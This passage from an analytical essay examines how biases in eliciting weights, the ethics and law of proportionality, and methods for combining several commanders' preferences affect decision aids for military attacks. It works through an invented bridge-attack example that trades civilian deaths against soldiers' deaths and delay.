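*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports an internet experiment on how often the weighting method changes the decision. The 407 participants, mostly students, each named three jobs they might take, chose two to five criteria and weighted them by five methods in random order. All five methods put the same job first for 69 percent of participants, so the recommended job depended on the method for nearly a third. The methods gave the same full ranking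 for 56 percent.

The participants could not tell from the results that anything was wrong. They rated how well each method's scores matched their own opinions, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the averages were all between 2.4 and 2.8. A commander's approval of a ranking is therefore weak evidence that the weights behind it are right.

When people express weights in words, someone still has to choose the numbers. In standard AHP, "strongly more important" means five times as important. The researchers gave some participants a different scale on which the same phrase meant 2.33 times. People chose the phrase about equally often, 22 percent of the time on the standard scale and 18 percent on the other. If a planning tool asked officers for verbal judgements, whoever wrote the conversion table would therefore largely determine its exchange rates.

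Anchoring also affects answers to trade-off questions, where the weights people give depend partly on which criterion the analyst uses as the yardstick for the others. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 online participants in six European countries choose a flat by rent, commute and distance to the shops. When the most important criterion was the yardstick, the weights averaged 0.592, 0.272 and 0.135, from the most important criterion to the least. When the least important was the yardstick, they averaged 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116.

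Even small differences like those could change whose death the model weights more heavily. Suppose a commander at the bridge gave those same two sets of weights to civilian deaths, own deaths and delay, in that order. A soldier's death would count as 0.9 civilian deaths with the first set and 1.2 with the second. Which result the model used would depend on the criterion the analyst had picked as the yardstick.

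The effects of several biased answers may also accumulate over an interview in favour of one option, as Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020) warn in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*. For example, if every question starts from the civilian toll and the commander adjusts too little from it each time, the errors may all push the weights the same way.

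### When the criteria are lives and security

Questions about deaths involve moral pressure, unlike choosing a flat. Psychologists have studied several effects that may influence a commander's answers more than the starting number on a scale does.

One bias is the prominence effect, in which people choosing between options favour the one that is better on the most important criterion more than their own trade-off answers would justify. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic demonstrated it in 1988 with two road-safety programmes. One would hold yearly casualties to 500 for $55 million, and the other would hold them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the first. Other people saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only a few percent of them gave figures that implied a preference for the first.

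Slovic has since argued that national security is prominent in the same way, so leaders who sincerely value foreign civilians' lives still choose the option that looks safest for their own side. The bridge commander might say in the interview that a soldier's death is as bad as 1.6 civilian deaths, a weight that favours plan B. Then, when shown the three plans, he might pick plan C, which loses the fewest soldiers and is the easiest to defend to their families. His choice would conflict with his stated weight, and neither is obviously the true measure of his values. The effect is also a reason to be cautious about inferring weights from commanders' past decisions.

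People also respond weakly to large numbers of deaths. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, participants saw more benefit in saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000. In a model, this insensitivity would appear as a value function that flattens as deaths rise. Its effect depends on how many deaths are at stake. If the bridge commander thought each further ten civilian deaths mattered less than the ten before, plan B's lead would grow, because B avoids most of the first deaths, and those would count most. In a battle for a large city, the same curve would make 225 deaths look hardly worse than 200. The analyst should ask the commander whether he accepts that, because few people would defend it if asked directly.

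Some people refuse to answer. Philip Tetlock and colleagues told participants about a hospital director who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. Participants condemned him if he chose the money, but they also thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide to save the child. An officer may reasonably fear the same reaction if he names an exchange rate between soldiers and civilians in front of his staff. If he refuses, someone still has to enter weights into the software. If a programmer enters equal weights because they seem neutral, the tool recommends plan A.

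Other people answer readily because they want a particular result. A logistics officer who needs the bridge open early only has to score delay at 70 instead of 60 to put plan A first. No one could tell that answer from one given in honest uncertainty. We can learn little from laboratory experiments about how common this is because, as Pöyhönen points out, student subjects have no commitment to the final result. One precaution is to collect the weights before the staff drafts any plans, much as the Army's base-closure analysts drew up their matrix before the data arrived. Officers would then find it harder to work out which answer helps their side, though a service can often guess.

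### Which remedies have evidence?

For a range that changes after the interview, the safest remedy is not to ask anyone to adjust. If the value function is a straight line and the new range is *T* times as long as the old one, the new weight follows from the old weight *w*:

$$w'=\frac{T\,w}{1-w+T\,w}$$

With *w* = 0.417 and *T* = 2, this gives 0.588, the weight on civilian deaths in the last row of the table. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt cite a 1977 analysis of nuclear waste sites, which used this kind of rule to recalculate experts' weights. The rule works only if the original weight reflected the original range.

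Monat proposes the opposite approach. The decision maker sets one broad range from experience, uses it for every decision and states simple importance weights, which people find natural. For civilian deaths, though, the right range is unclear, and a worst case of 100 would give a very different exchange rate from a worst case of 10,000. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on people's own intuitive ranges were no better than weights for ranges the experimenters had set.

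The evidence is mixed on whether training reduces these biases. Virtanen and colleagues cite two studies for their view that it does little to prevent them, and prefer to change the procedure. Pöyhönen found some sign that people who learned how the method worked showed smaller biases, but her groups were small and she calls the results very preliminary. For anchoring in general, Sun and colleagues report in their review that warnings and rewards for accuracy often have limited effects, while restructuring the task works more consistently. Professional expertise doesn't reliably prevent anchoring either. In one experiment they cite, a roll of the dice could influence the sentences legal professionals proposed.

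Experiments directly support some changes of procedure, but all of them involved civilian choices. In the Tehran experiment, grouping the criteria and weighting one group at a time reduced equalising bias with all five methods. But the weights then depend on how the analyst groups the criteria, which can introduce another bias. In Sun and colleagues' study, asking trade-off questions with both yardsticks produced weights between the two extremes, or at one of them for the least important criterion. This result comes largely from the arithmetic, because the method calculates the weights that best fit both sets of answers. The compromise is sensible if the two errors are about the same size, which the study could not check.

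Lahtinen and colleagues apply the same idea to the order of questions, designing interviews so that the biases should cancel out. One technique is to change the reference point during the interview. In the bridge example, the analyst could start some questions from civilian deaths and others from delay. This seems worth doing because it takes little extra effort, but nobody has shown that it works for commanders.

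Consistency checks are good at finding slips and misunderstandings but poor at finding a steady bias, since a commander who calls every criterion equally important passes perfectly. Using several methods, as the Finnish commanders did, exposes more of this bias because the methods start from different numbers. But if the methods disagree, the analyst still doesn't know which answer to believe.

The remaining option is to accept intervals instead of exact numbers, as the interval version of swing weighting does. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) reviews such methods. Pöyhönen reports that one of them helped groups structure their discussion in a traffic planning experiment, but this does not show that it reduced bias. If someone's answers are all biased towards equal weights, intervals around those answers will have the same bias.

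Intervals at least show how close a decision is. Suppose the bridge commander keeps civilian deaths at 100 points but allows for an error of 10 percent either way in his other two scores. Own deaths then get between 72 and 88 points, and delay between 54 and 66. Plan C never comes first within those ranges. Plan B comes first almost everywhere, but plan A overtakes it when both scores are near the top of their ranges, so the staff should bring the commander both plans.

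## Can soldiers' and civilians' lives be placed on one scale?

The commander at the bridge gave answers that imply one soldier's death is as bad as 1.6 civilian deaths. Some lawyers and philosophers think no such number should exist. Others accept such a number in principle but disagree about how high it may be, and at least one would call 1.6 too high.

### The case for stating a rate

Commanders trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives even if they never state a rate. If the rates differ from one commander to the next, more soldiers and more civilians can die. In an invented example, one commander accepts 4 more deaths among his troops to spare 4 civilians, while another refuses to accept 2 more to spare 20. If each had decided the other way, 2 fewer soldiers and 16 fewer civilians would have died. An army can spot such a pair of decisions only if someone records what each commander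 gave up.

Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, argues that on any definition of proportionality a commander must weigh moral harms against moral benefits. These weights enter software even if nobody states them. Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that every AI decision aid reflects human values, priorities and design choices.

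The argument has a gap, though, because a single choice shows only an upper or lower limit on an officer's rate, and some officers have no single rate. Comparing the two commanders also assumes that their missions mattered equally. The argument is a good one for reviewing a series of past decisions, but a weaker one for making a commander name a number before his next decision.

### Is there a common measure?

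The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that proportionality compares "unlike quantities and values". Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, quotes this remark and an Israeli military manual, which says there is no set formula for weighing civilian damage against military benefit. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both, as is plausibly the case for hours saved at a bridge and families killed in a cellar.

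People can still compare such things without an exchange rate when the difference is large. In 1998 President Clinton removed a tannery owned by Osama bin Laden from a target list. According to the 9/11 Commission, which Chapa quotes, Clinton saw "little point in killing uninvolved people" without doing bin Laden significant harm.

Close cases are more revealing. Suppose the bridge commander cannot choose between plan B, the delayed attack, and plan C, the siege. His staff then finds a way to reduce the expected civilian deaths in plan B from five to four. If he had thought the plans exactly equal, this improvement should make him choose plan B. If he still cannot choose, he did not think the plans equal or either one better, and no pair of exact scores can represent that view.

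A decision analyst would reply that the commander is merely unsure of his own weights. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, but either one is a reason for a decision aid to use ranges of weights instead of a single set.

The law gives some guidance on close cases. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the rules, which Gisel cites, the interests of civilians should prevail in cases that leave room for hesitation.

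### Judgement in context

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) objects to any attempt to turn proportionality into arithmetic. Dorsey argues that commanders must judge each attack in its circumstances, and that this is intentionally difficult because the stakes are so high. A commander may stay anchored to a software casualty estimate even after new information suggests otherwise. Officers who keep following recommendations may also lose the ability to judge for themselves. Greipl similarly worries that legal reasoning could gradually turn into optimisation without users noticing.

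These objections apply more strongly to weights that an army stores and reuses than to weights that a commander gives for one operation after seeing the plans and the place. The forecast itself can also anchor a commander, because an estimate of 30 civilian deaths can influence the decision whether or not anyone multiplies it by a weight. But no staff can plan responsibly without some estimate.

But some relevant circumstances are missing from the model. If the brigade has told families to shelter in a school, it has an obligation to them that a count of expected deaths leaves out. An analyst could add a criterion for broken promises, but only after someone had thought of it.

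### How many deaths can a mission gain offset?

Even within fixed ranges, a weighted sum can let speed and soldiers' lives outweigh civilian deaths. Under the bridge weights, a plan that takes the bridge at once, loses no soldiers and kills 40 civilians scores 0.583, higher than the 0.417 for a plan that kills no civilians but arrives 48 hours late and loses 20 soldiers.

Giving civilian deaths more than half the total weight would reverse that result, and a curved value function could make later deaths count more than earlier ones. Neither change sets a limit on deaths, because any number in the range could still be traded off against other goals.

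Defenders of weights can answer that the law doesn't set a maximum number of civilian deaths either, since what counts as excessive depends on the military advantage. But the law does restrict which advantages count. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, explains that the words "concrete and direct" prevent a commander from weighing civilian deaths against the value of winning the whole war. A mission criterion that included distant strategic benefits would therefore let a model offset more deaths than the law allows. Restricting the criterion fixes that error, but some people think that certain numbers of deaths are unacceptable whatever the military advantage, and only a separate limit can represent their view.

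### Does the safety of troops count as military advantage?

If the attackers' safety is part of the military advantage, an attack that is safer for them may lawfully kill more civilians. Geiss, in *The Principle of Proportionality*, describes considerable controversy over how far their safety counts. When Australia ratified the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the proportionality rule, it declared that military advantage includes "the security of attacking forces".

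Geiss compares two attacks on the same enemy tank. If the tank is driving through a village, the advantage of destroying it is one tank fewer. If it is firing at the attackers' comrades, the advantage also includes protecting them. The bridge is a harder case because heavy artillery protects the brigade there only in comparison with some other attack the commander could have ordered. Geiss points out that comparing a planned attack with a hypothetical one adds another kind of speculation to the usual doubt about what the planned attack will do.

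Luban accepts that the safety of troops counts, but not without limit. If there were no limit, as the legal scholar Gary Solis put it, an attacker with superior arms could use overwhelming firepower "and call any civilian casualties collateral". Luban interprets the treaty as forbidding an army to save a number of its soldiers by choosing tactics that kill a larger number of additional civilians. He concedes that the treaty does not say this explicitly. Other lawyers could reasonably reply that "excessive" need not mean "greater than one for one".

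The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a different threshold for a war crime, covering only harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage. Luban thinks the two added words weaken the standard considerably, though the Red Cross argued, in a paper that Geiss quotes, that they do not change existing law. A developer who took the criminal threshold as the legal limit could build an aid that permits attacks the treaty forbids.

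Luban also warns against counting soldiers twice. Officers sometimes say that a soldier's life matters more than a civilian's because the soldier is an "asset" to the mission as well as a person. Luban replies that an army may order an asset to die for the mission, so an officer cannot add that military value to the soldier's own interest in surviving. And if the soldier gets credit for lives he might save later, the civilian should too, since she might be a surgeon. A weighted model can also count soldiers twice. If its forecast of mission success already reflects the fighting strength lost through casualties, the weight on soldiers' deaths should cover only their loss as people.

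### What does precaution require of soldiers?

The duty of precautions extends only to what is "feasible". Geiss quotes a definition from treaties on mines and incendiary weapons that counts precautions as feasible if they are practicable in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Risk to troops is presumably one of the military considerations, but the definition gives no level of risk at which a precaution becomes impracticable.

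According to Luban, "feasible" precautions cannot include everything technically possible regardless of the danger to soldiers, but they also cannot be limited to those that add no danger, because the duty would then require almost nothing. The treaty sets no number for how much risk soldiers must accept between these extremes. However, the law of war protects civilians equally, whatever their nationality, so a decision aid that gave foreign civilians a lower weight when checking for precautions would misapply the law.

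### Kasher and Yadlin against Margalit and Walzer

The best-known moral dispute is about nationality and control. In 2005, Asa Kasher, the philosopher who co-wrote the Israeli study of the night raid, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, published a doctrine for fighting terrorism. As Luban summarises it, the army's first priority is to minimise harm to the state's own civilians and others under its effective control, followed by its soldiers and then civilians outside its control.

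They start from the claim that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", in Israel often a conscript, and that the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. They argue that when the state does not control an area, it is not responsible for the fact that terrorists live among other people there, and so has no reason to endanger its soldiers for those people's sake.

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered in 2009 with four imagined cases. In each, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, captures an Israeli kibbutz, and the Israeli army has to retake it. The civilians inside might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, foreign protesters against Israel, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought there as shields. Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers must take the same risks in all four cases. Their rule, which *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*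 quotes and criticises, is to fight "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants".

Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that the cases missed the point, because the kibbutz is in territory Israel controls. They agreed that an army must accept costs to reduce civilian harm, but denied that "cost" has to mean danger to soldiers. Israel, for example, had made more than 150,000 warning calls during its 2008–2009 operation in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army doesn't control a place it has to fight its way into. They added that some people always stay after a warning, because they are old, sick or caring for someone, or have nowhere to go. Finding out whether anyone has stayed will probably put soldiers at risk.

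McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, objects to the doctrine on different grounds, arguing that a state's duty to its soldiers cannot give them permission to shift harm onto strangers. Similarly, if a mother sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself at all costs, her duty to him does not entitle him to injure bystanders. This objection seems the most serious because it applies even if states do owe their own citizens more.

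Another argument on the soldiers' side does not depend on citizenship. *Preferring One's Own Civilians* challenges the view that soldiers must bear most of the risk because they endanger civilians, and appeals instead to everyone's permission to defend themselves. That permission might cover a soldier under fire more easily than a planner choosing artillery the day before.

### Luban's ratio

Luban agrees with Margalit and Walzer about nationality. A soldier has a special duty to protect his own people from the enemy, he argues, but the duty to protect people from the soldier's own violence is owed to everyone. He also proposes a measure, the risk transfer ratio, for comparing a tactic that is safer for soldiers with one that is safer for civilians:

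$$\text{risk transfer ratio}=\frac{\text{extra risk to civilians}}{\text{risk that soldiers avoid}}$$

His example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who shouted a warning before throwing grenades into French cellars. Suppose that without a warning any civilians inside will certainly be hurt, and that with one Richards has an even chance of being hurt if Germans are there. The ratio is 2 to 1. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, his risk falls to 5 percent, and Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1. (Allowing for the one cellar in ten with no civilians in it would make it 18 to 1.)

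Luban holds that equal respect for lives rules out a ratio above one. He adds that a soldier's honour may require him to accept more risk than he spares civilians, perhaps much more. Luban asked several American officers who taught ethics at West Point, and one wrote that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. Luban admits that the group was small and unrepresentative.

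In the bridge example, choosing plan A over plan B saves 7 soldiers and kills 25 more civilians, or about 3.6 civilians per soldier saved. Luban's ceiling forbids that choice if its only purpose is to protect the troops. But plan A also takes the bridge a day sooner, which the ratio doesn't count. Choosing plan C over plan B saves 10 soldiers and kills 7 more civilians, a ratio of 0.7, which is under the ceiling but might still fall short of what honour requires.

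| Position | Foreign civilian deaths that one soldier's death may outweigh |
|---|---|
| Kasher and Yadlin, as a strict ranking | No fixed limit |
| Margalit and Walzer | The same number as for the army's own civilians |
| Luban, equal lives | At most 1 |
| Luban, with a soldier's honour | Less than 1 |

The first row is harsher than the full doctrine, which also requires the army to minimise harm to bystanders and weigh it against the military benefit. Margalit and Walzer give no number, but the analyst could apply their rule in the interview by asking the commander how many deaths he would accept if the people near the bridge were his own citizens, then using that answer for foreigners.

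None of these positions sets a constant exchange rate. Margalit and Walzer exempt soldiers from suicidal risks and from risks that would make the mission impossibly difficult. Luban thinks it may be fair to ask Richards to accept a 5 percent chance of death or injury, but that 50 percent is probably too much, even though the ratio is still 2 to 1. A linear weight on soldiers' deaths cannot represent that difference, because it doesn't depend on how much danger each soldier faces.

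### Judging the commander's character

Stephen de Wijze, Daniel Statman and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan draw a different lesson from the survey in which experts failed to agree on acceptable numbers of deaths. In *In Bello Proportionality*, they suggest viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or totals of harm and benefit. The question is then roughly whether a commander with the right qualities, such as courage and concern for the innocent, would have ordered the attack.

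This fits how people often judge soldiers. Walzer, for example, praised Richards for "fighting well" without calculating a ratio. Armies can also select and train officers for those qualities, which gives them a way to address proportionality when nobody can supply the number.

Appealing to character helps less in choosing between plans B and C. Two conscientious officers could still choose differently, which is the disagreement that prompted the proposal. A program also cannot score plans by the commander's character. Someone who accepts the proposal should therefore leave the final comparison to the commander and use software for the forecasts.

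### Designs between one score and none

A staff could use hard limits to exclude unlawful plans and apply weights only to the rest. If its lawyers concluded that plan A's 30 expected civilian deaths were excessive, plan A would be excluded regardless of its speed, and the weights would rank plan B above plan C. But people would have to make this legal judgement for each plan, because proportionality has no fixed threshold that a programmer could enter once. The weights would also still need an exchange rate between soldiers' and civilians' lives to rank the plans that pass.

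Priority orderings avoid exchange rates by comparing plans on the most important criterion and using the next one only to break ties. The Protocol contains such a rule, under which an attacker choosing among targets that offer a similar military advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, applied strictly to the bridge, would select plan C because it loses the fewest soldiers. It would select plan B if the civilians were the army's own.

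A strict ordering lets a tiny difference decide the ranking. If soldiers' lives come first, a new plan that lost three soldiers and killed no civilians would rank below plan C, which loses two soldiers and kills 12 civilians. Treating similar numbers as ties can instead produce a circular ranking. Suppose the staff counts a difference of up to three soldiers as a tie, and three plans lose 2, 5 and 8 soldiers and kill 20, 10 and 0 civilians, respectively. The second plan beats the first and the third beats the second, because each kills fewer civilians. But the first beats the third, because it loses six fewer soldiers.

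The most cautious design shows each plan's outcomes without combining them into a total. For the bridge, the screen could show that moving from plan C to plan B saves 24 hours and 7 civilians but loses 10 more soldiers. The commander would see what he was giving up without anyone having to assign it a value beforehand. This works for three plans but not for the 2,041 in the Finnish experiment, so software would have to shorten the list. It can safely drop any plan that is worse than another on at least one criterion and better on none. If too many remain, it could keep only the plans that rank first under some set of weights within a range the commander accepts. This reintroduces exchange rates, but only to decide which plans he sees.

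## How can the weights of several commanders be combined?

Analysts can average several commanders' weights, have the commanders discuss them until they agree, or have the commanders vote on the plans instead. The top-ranked plan can depend on the method used, even when everyone answers honestly. The published defence cases concern deploying aircraft, cutting vehicle fleets, choosing technologies and judging naval capability. None of them combines commanders' weights on civilian deaths, so the examples below that involve lives are invented.

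### Whose weights count?

In most operations one commander is responsible for the decision, so a decision aid should use his weights and treat his staff's as advice. If the aid averaged his weights equally with those of nine staff officers, he would have a tenth of the say over a plan he has to answer for.

Past commanders' weights are more useful as a comparison for the current commander's weights than as a substitute for them. An analyst could tell the commander that he puts more weight on his own troops' deaths than 18 of 20 earlier commanders did, and ask him why. He may have a good reason, since priorities can change from one operation to the next, as they did for one of the Finnish air commanders.

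A coalition may have nobody who can set the weights for every member, because each country keeps its own legal obligations and rules of engagement. Many national rules are limits, which should not be averaged. Suppose one ally forbids its forces to join any attack expected to kill more than 10 civilians, and another allows 30. An average limit of 20 would permit attacks that the first ally forbids. The staff should apply each ally's limit to its own forces and combine weights only for the plans that remain. At the bridge, the stricter ally could take part only in plan B.

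### A plan that nobody put first

Suppose two commanders must agree on one of the three plans for the bridge: A (attack at once behind heavy artillery), B (wait a day and use little artillery) or C (surround the defenders). They use the same ranges and straight-line value functions as before, and they use delay to measure the mission objective.

| Weights on mission, own force, civilians | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
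|---|---|---|---|
| Commander 1: 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 | **0.688** | 0.645 | 0.325 |
| Commander 2: 0.05, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.513 | 0.643 | **0.755** |
| Mean: 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.600 | **0.644** | 0.540 |

Commander 1 would choose plan A and commander 2 would choose plan C, but their average weights put plan B first. When the commanders share ranges and value functions, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores:

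$$\sum_i \frac{w_i^{(1)}+w_i^{(2)}}{2}\,v_i(a)=\frac{V_1(a)+V_2(a)}{2}$$

If both commanders prefer one plan to another, that plan also has the higher average score. Plan B has the highest average score because both commanders rank it second and neither thinks it much worse than his favourite. On each commander's own scale, plan B scores about 0.04 below commander 1's favourite and about 0.11 below commander 2's. Plan A scores about 0.24 below commander 2's favourite, and plan C scores about 0.36 below commander 1's.

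Kirkwood (1972) argues in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, a Navy-funded report, that no objective test can establish that two people mean the same thing by a score. For example, a host can make only one drink for two guests. One ranks coffee first, tea second and chocolate last, and the other ranks them the opposite way. Tea may be an unfair compromise, because one guest may be happy with anything while the other can't stand tea. Scores from 1 to 10 would help only if both guests meant the same thing by a 6. The commanders' scales likewise run from 0 to 1 by convention, so commander 2's loss of 0.11 need not be worse than commander 1's loss of 0.04.

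Whether plan B is fair also depends on what the weights represent. If two allies are dividing danger between their own contingents, a compromise between their weights is a reasonable way to share it. But if the weights represent what each commander believes a civilian's life should count for, one of them may be wrong, and averaging does nothing for the civilians. Under commander 1's weights, a soldier's death equals 0.25 civilian deaths, and under commander 2's it equals 1.8. The averaged weights imply 1.1, which neither commander believes. Plan B also loses 12 soldiers, more than either of the other plans. The two commanders could reasonably accept plan B after looking at it, but nobody should store the averaged weights as their shared values.

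Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Commander 1 can put plan A first by claiming a weight of 0.63 on the mission instead of 0.55, and 0.32 on civilians instead of 0.40.

### Geometric means, medians and mismatched ranges

Users of AHP, the method based on pairwise comparisons, often combine judgements with a geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product. This suits ratios because the result doesn't depend on which criterion comes first. If one commander says speed matters four times as much as own losses and another says the reverse, the ratios of speed to losses are 4 and ¼. Their geometric mean is 1, so the two criteria get equal weight. Their ordinary mean is about 2.1, which implies that speed matters more, but averaging the ratios of losses to speed also gives about 2.1, which implies that losses matter more.

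Taking the geometric mean of the weights in the table and rescaling gives 0.217 to the mission, 0.197 to own force and 0.586 to civilians. Civilians get more weight than either commander gave them, because the geometric mean shrinks the weights of the criteria on which the two disagree most. The combined weights can also reverse a ranking on which both commanders agree. Suppose one plan takes the bridge at once, loses 2 soldiers and kills 25 civilians, while another takes it a day later, loses 14 soldiers and kills 5 civilians. Both commanders prefer the first plan, but the combined weights rank the second higher. Some people may welcome that result, but it comes from the formula rather than anyone's judgement.

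Medians are harder to manipulate. Suppose the commander from the original bridge interview, whose weights are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, joins the other two. His weight is the middle one on every criterion, so the medians are his weights, and commander 1 can't change them by exaggerating his priorities. In other groups the medians may not add up to 1, in which case the analyst has to rescale them.

All of these formulas fail if the commanders answered over different ranges. Suppose two commanders have identical priorities, but an analyst asked one about 0 to 40 civilian deaths and the other about 0 to 80. The first commander's weights are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, and the second's are 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59. Each set ranks plan B first when used with its own range. The average of the two sets is 0.21, 0.28 and 0.50. On the wider range, it scores plan A at 0.741 and plan B at 0.691, so it recommends plan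 A even though both commanders prefer plan B. The analyst must convert all the weights to one range before averaging them.

Commanders' value functions for a criterion may also differ in shape. *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) shows that, for the group's scores to match a weighted average of the members' scores, the group's value function for each criterion must give more influence to the members who give that criterion more weight. Averaging the weights and the value functions separately generally gives a different answer.

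### Voting on plans, and Arrow's theorem

Commanders could avoid combining weights by voting on the plans. Suppose three commanders each give 0.8 of the weight to a different concern and 0.1 to each of the other two. The one who cares most about the mission ranks the bridge plans A, B, C. The one who cares most about civilians ranks them B, C, A, and the one who cares most about his own troops ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

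The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Such a cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the chair puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins, but if the chair starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered methods that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and in the modern version of his theorem they have to meet five conditions:

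- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always gives an ordering, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

With at least two people and three options, no method meets all five conditions. An army with one responsible commander gives up the last condition on purpose. Allies who refuse to give it up could relax the first if their preferences are similar enough. Kirkwood describes Arrow's finding that majority voting works for an odd number of voters if the options fit on one scale and each person's preferences have a single peak along it. The preferences of commanders 1 and 2 fit a scale running from A through B to C. If a third commander put plan B first, plan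 B would win a majority against either of the other plans.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averaging weights, because Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs. He saw "no sense" in adding one person's utility to another's. Averaging weights therefore requires assuming that the commanders' scales are comparable.

### Harsanyi, Keeney and Kirkwood

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the main argument for adding. He assumed that each member's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of utility theory, and that the group's do too. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility for option *a* is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

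$$U(a)=\sum_{j} k_j\,u_j(a)$$

Here *u_j* is member *j*'s utility function and *k_j* is that member's influence. Baucells and Sarin show that when everyone's utilities are additive and everyone agrees on the value functions, the group's weight on each criterion is an average of the members' weights, with each member counted in proportion to *k_j*. So Harsanyi's theorem supports arithmetic averaging, provided the commanders' scores measure their attitudes to risk as well as their values. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so averaging the commanders' weights does not settle a disagreement about how many people a plan will kill.

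The theorem does not determine how much influence each member should have. In the two-commander example, this choice hardly matters because plan B ranks first as long as commander 1's share of the influence is between about 26 and 75 percent. In a closer case, allies would have to decide whether to count each country equally or in proportion to its troops or the risks it bears.

Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, adapted Arrow's conditions by replacing rankings with utilities. For uncertain options he again obtained a weighted sum, in which no member's influence is negative and at least two members have positive influence. A "benevolent dictator" can decide how much influence each member has, much as a superior commander might, or the group can decide together, though Keeney admits that its members may not agree. His condition against dictators is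 weak, since it allows one member to have 99 percent of the influence and another 1 percent. *A Note on a Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* (2012) proposes stricter versions that cap any one member's influence.

Harsanyi regarded the philosophical assumptions behind his theorem as "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin, 1994), but Kirkwood considers the assumption about indifference fairly strong. Suppose two allied contingents are considering two risky plans. Under the first, there are equal odds that both come through safely or both suffer heavy losses. Under the second, a coin toss decides which one suffers heavy losses and which comes through safely. Each contingent faces the same risk under both plans, so a weighted sum scores the plans equally, but many alliances would prefer the first because the contingents share the same fate.

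Keeney and Kirkwood (1975), in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*, derived forms for a group utility function from conditions that they judged suitable for some group decisions and not others. Kirkwood's earlier report gives a version that can include fairness. It assumes that when only one member's utility is uncertain, the group judges the gamble by that member's expected utility. It also assumes that when a choice affects only two members, the group's preference does not depend on how well off the others are. The group's utility must then be either a weighted sum or a product form, which for two members is

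$$U=k_1u_1+k_2u_2+K\,k_1k_2\,u_1u_2$$

With a positive *K*, the last term adds value to outcomes that are good for both members, so the allies would prefer to share a fate. But somebody still has to choose *K*, which is another value judgement to elicit.

### Discussion and Delphi rounds

Commanders who talk to each other can correct misunderstandings, which a formula cannot do. They can also strike a bargain that harms others. Suppose they agree on a weight of 0.40 for the mission, which commander 1 cares about, and 0.35 for own force, which commander 2 cares about. Each commander then has a weight on his criterion that is closer to his own original weight than to the other's. But only 0.25 remains for civilians, although both commanders originally gave them at least 0.40. With these weights, plan A ranks first.

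Baucells and Sarin's method prevents this. Two people agree on one weight, and the rest follow in the same proportions. If the two commanders agree on 0.30 for the mission, own force must get 0.25 and civilians 0.45. A group of n members needs only n − 1 such agreements, as long as the pairs link everyone together. Baucells and Sarin advise showing people the resulting ranking so they can see whether they have given up too much. They assume that every pair can reach an agreement, but a colonel may simply defer to a general.

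The Delphi method reduces that pressure by collecting answers anonymously over several rounds. Filcek (2001) used a modified version in *A Quantitative Decision Support Model to Aid Selection of Combat Aircraft Force*, a US Air Force master's thesis on choosing mixes of fighters and bombers to deploy. Interviews with 34 planning experts produced 22 factors, such as fuel storage, host-nation support and the enemy's strength. Six were pass-or-fail tests, and the thesis's tool scored the other 16.

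In the first round, experts from four Air Force organisations drew their value functions by hand. In the second round, Filcek emailed them a questionnaire asking how many times more important one swing was than another. He then sent back the lowest, highest and average weights with anonymous comments, and the experts could revise or defend their answers. The final averages also included weights that an earlier study had collected from a fifth organisation.

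The weights varied widely around their averages. The weight on the ability to resupply averaged 0.050 but ranged from 0.007 to 0.174. The weight on the enemy's capability compared with the Air Force's averaged 0.21 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.39.

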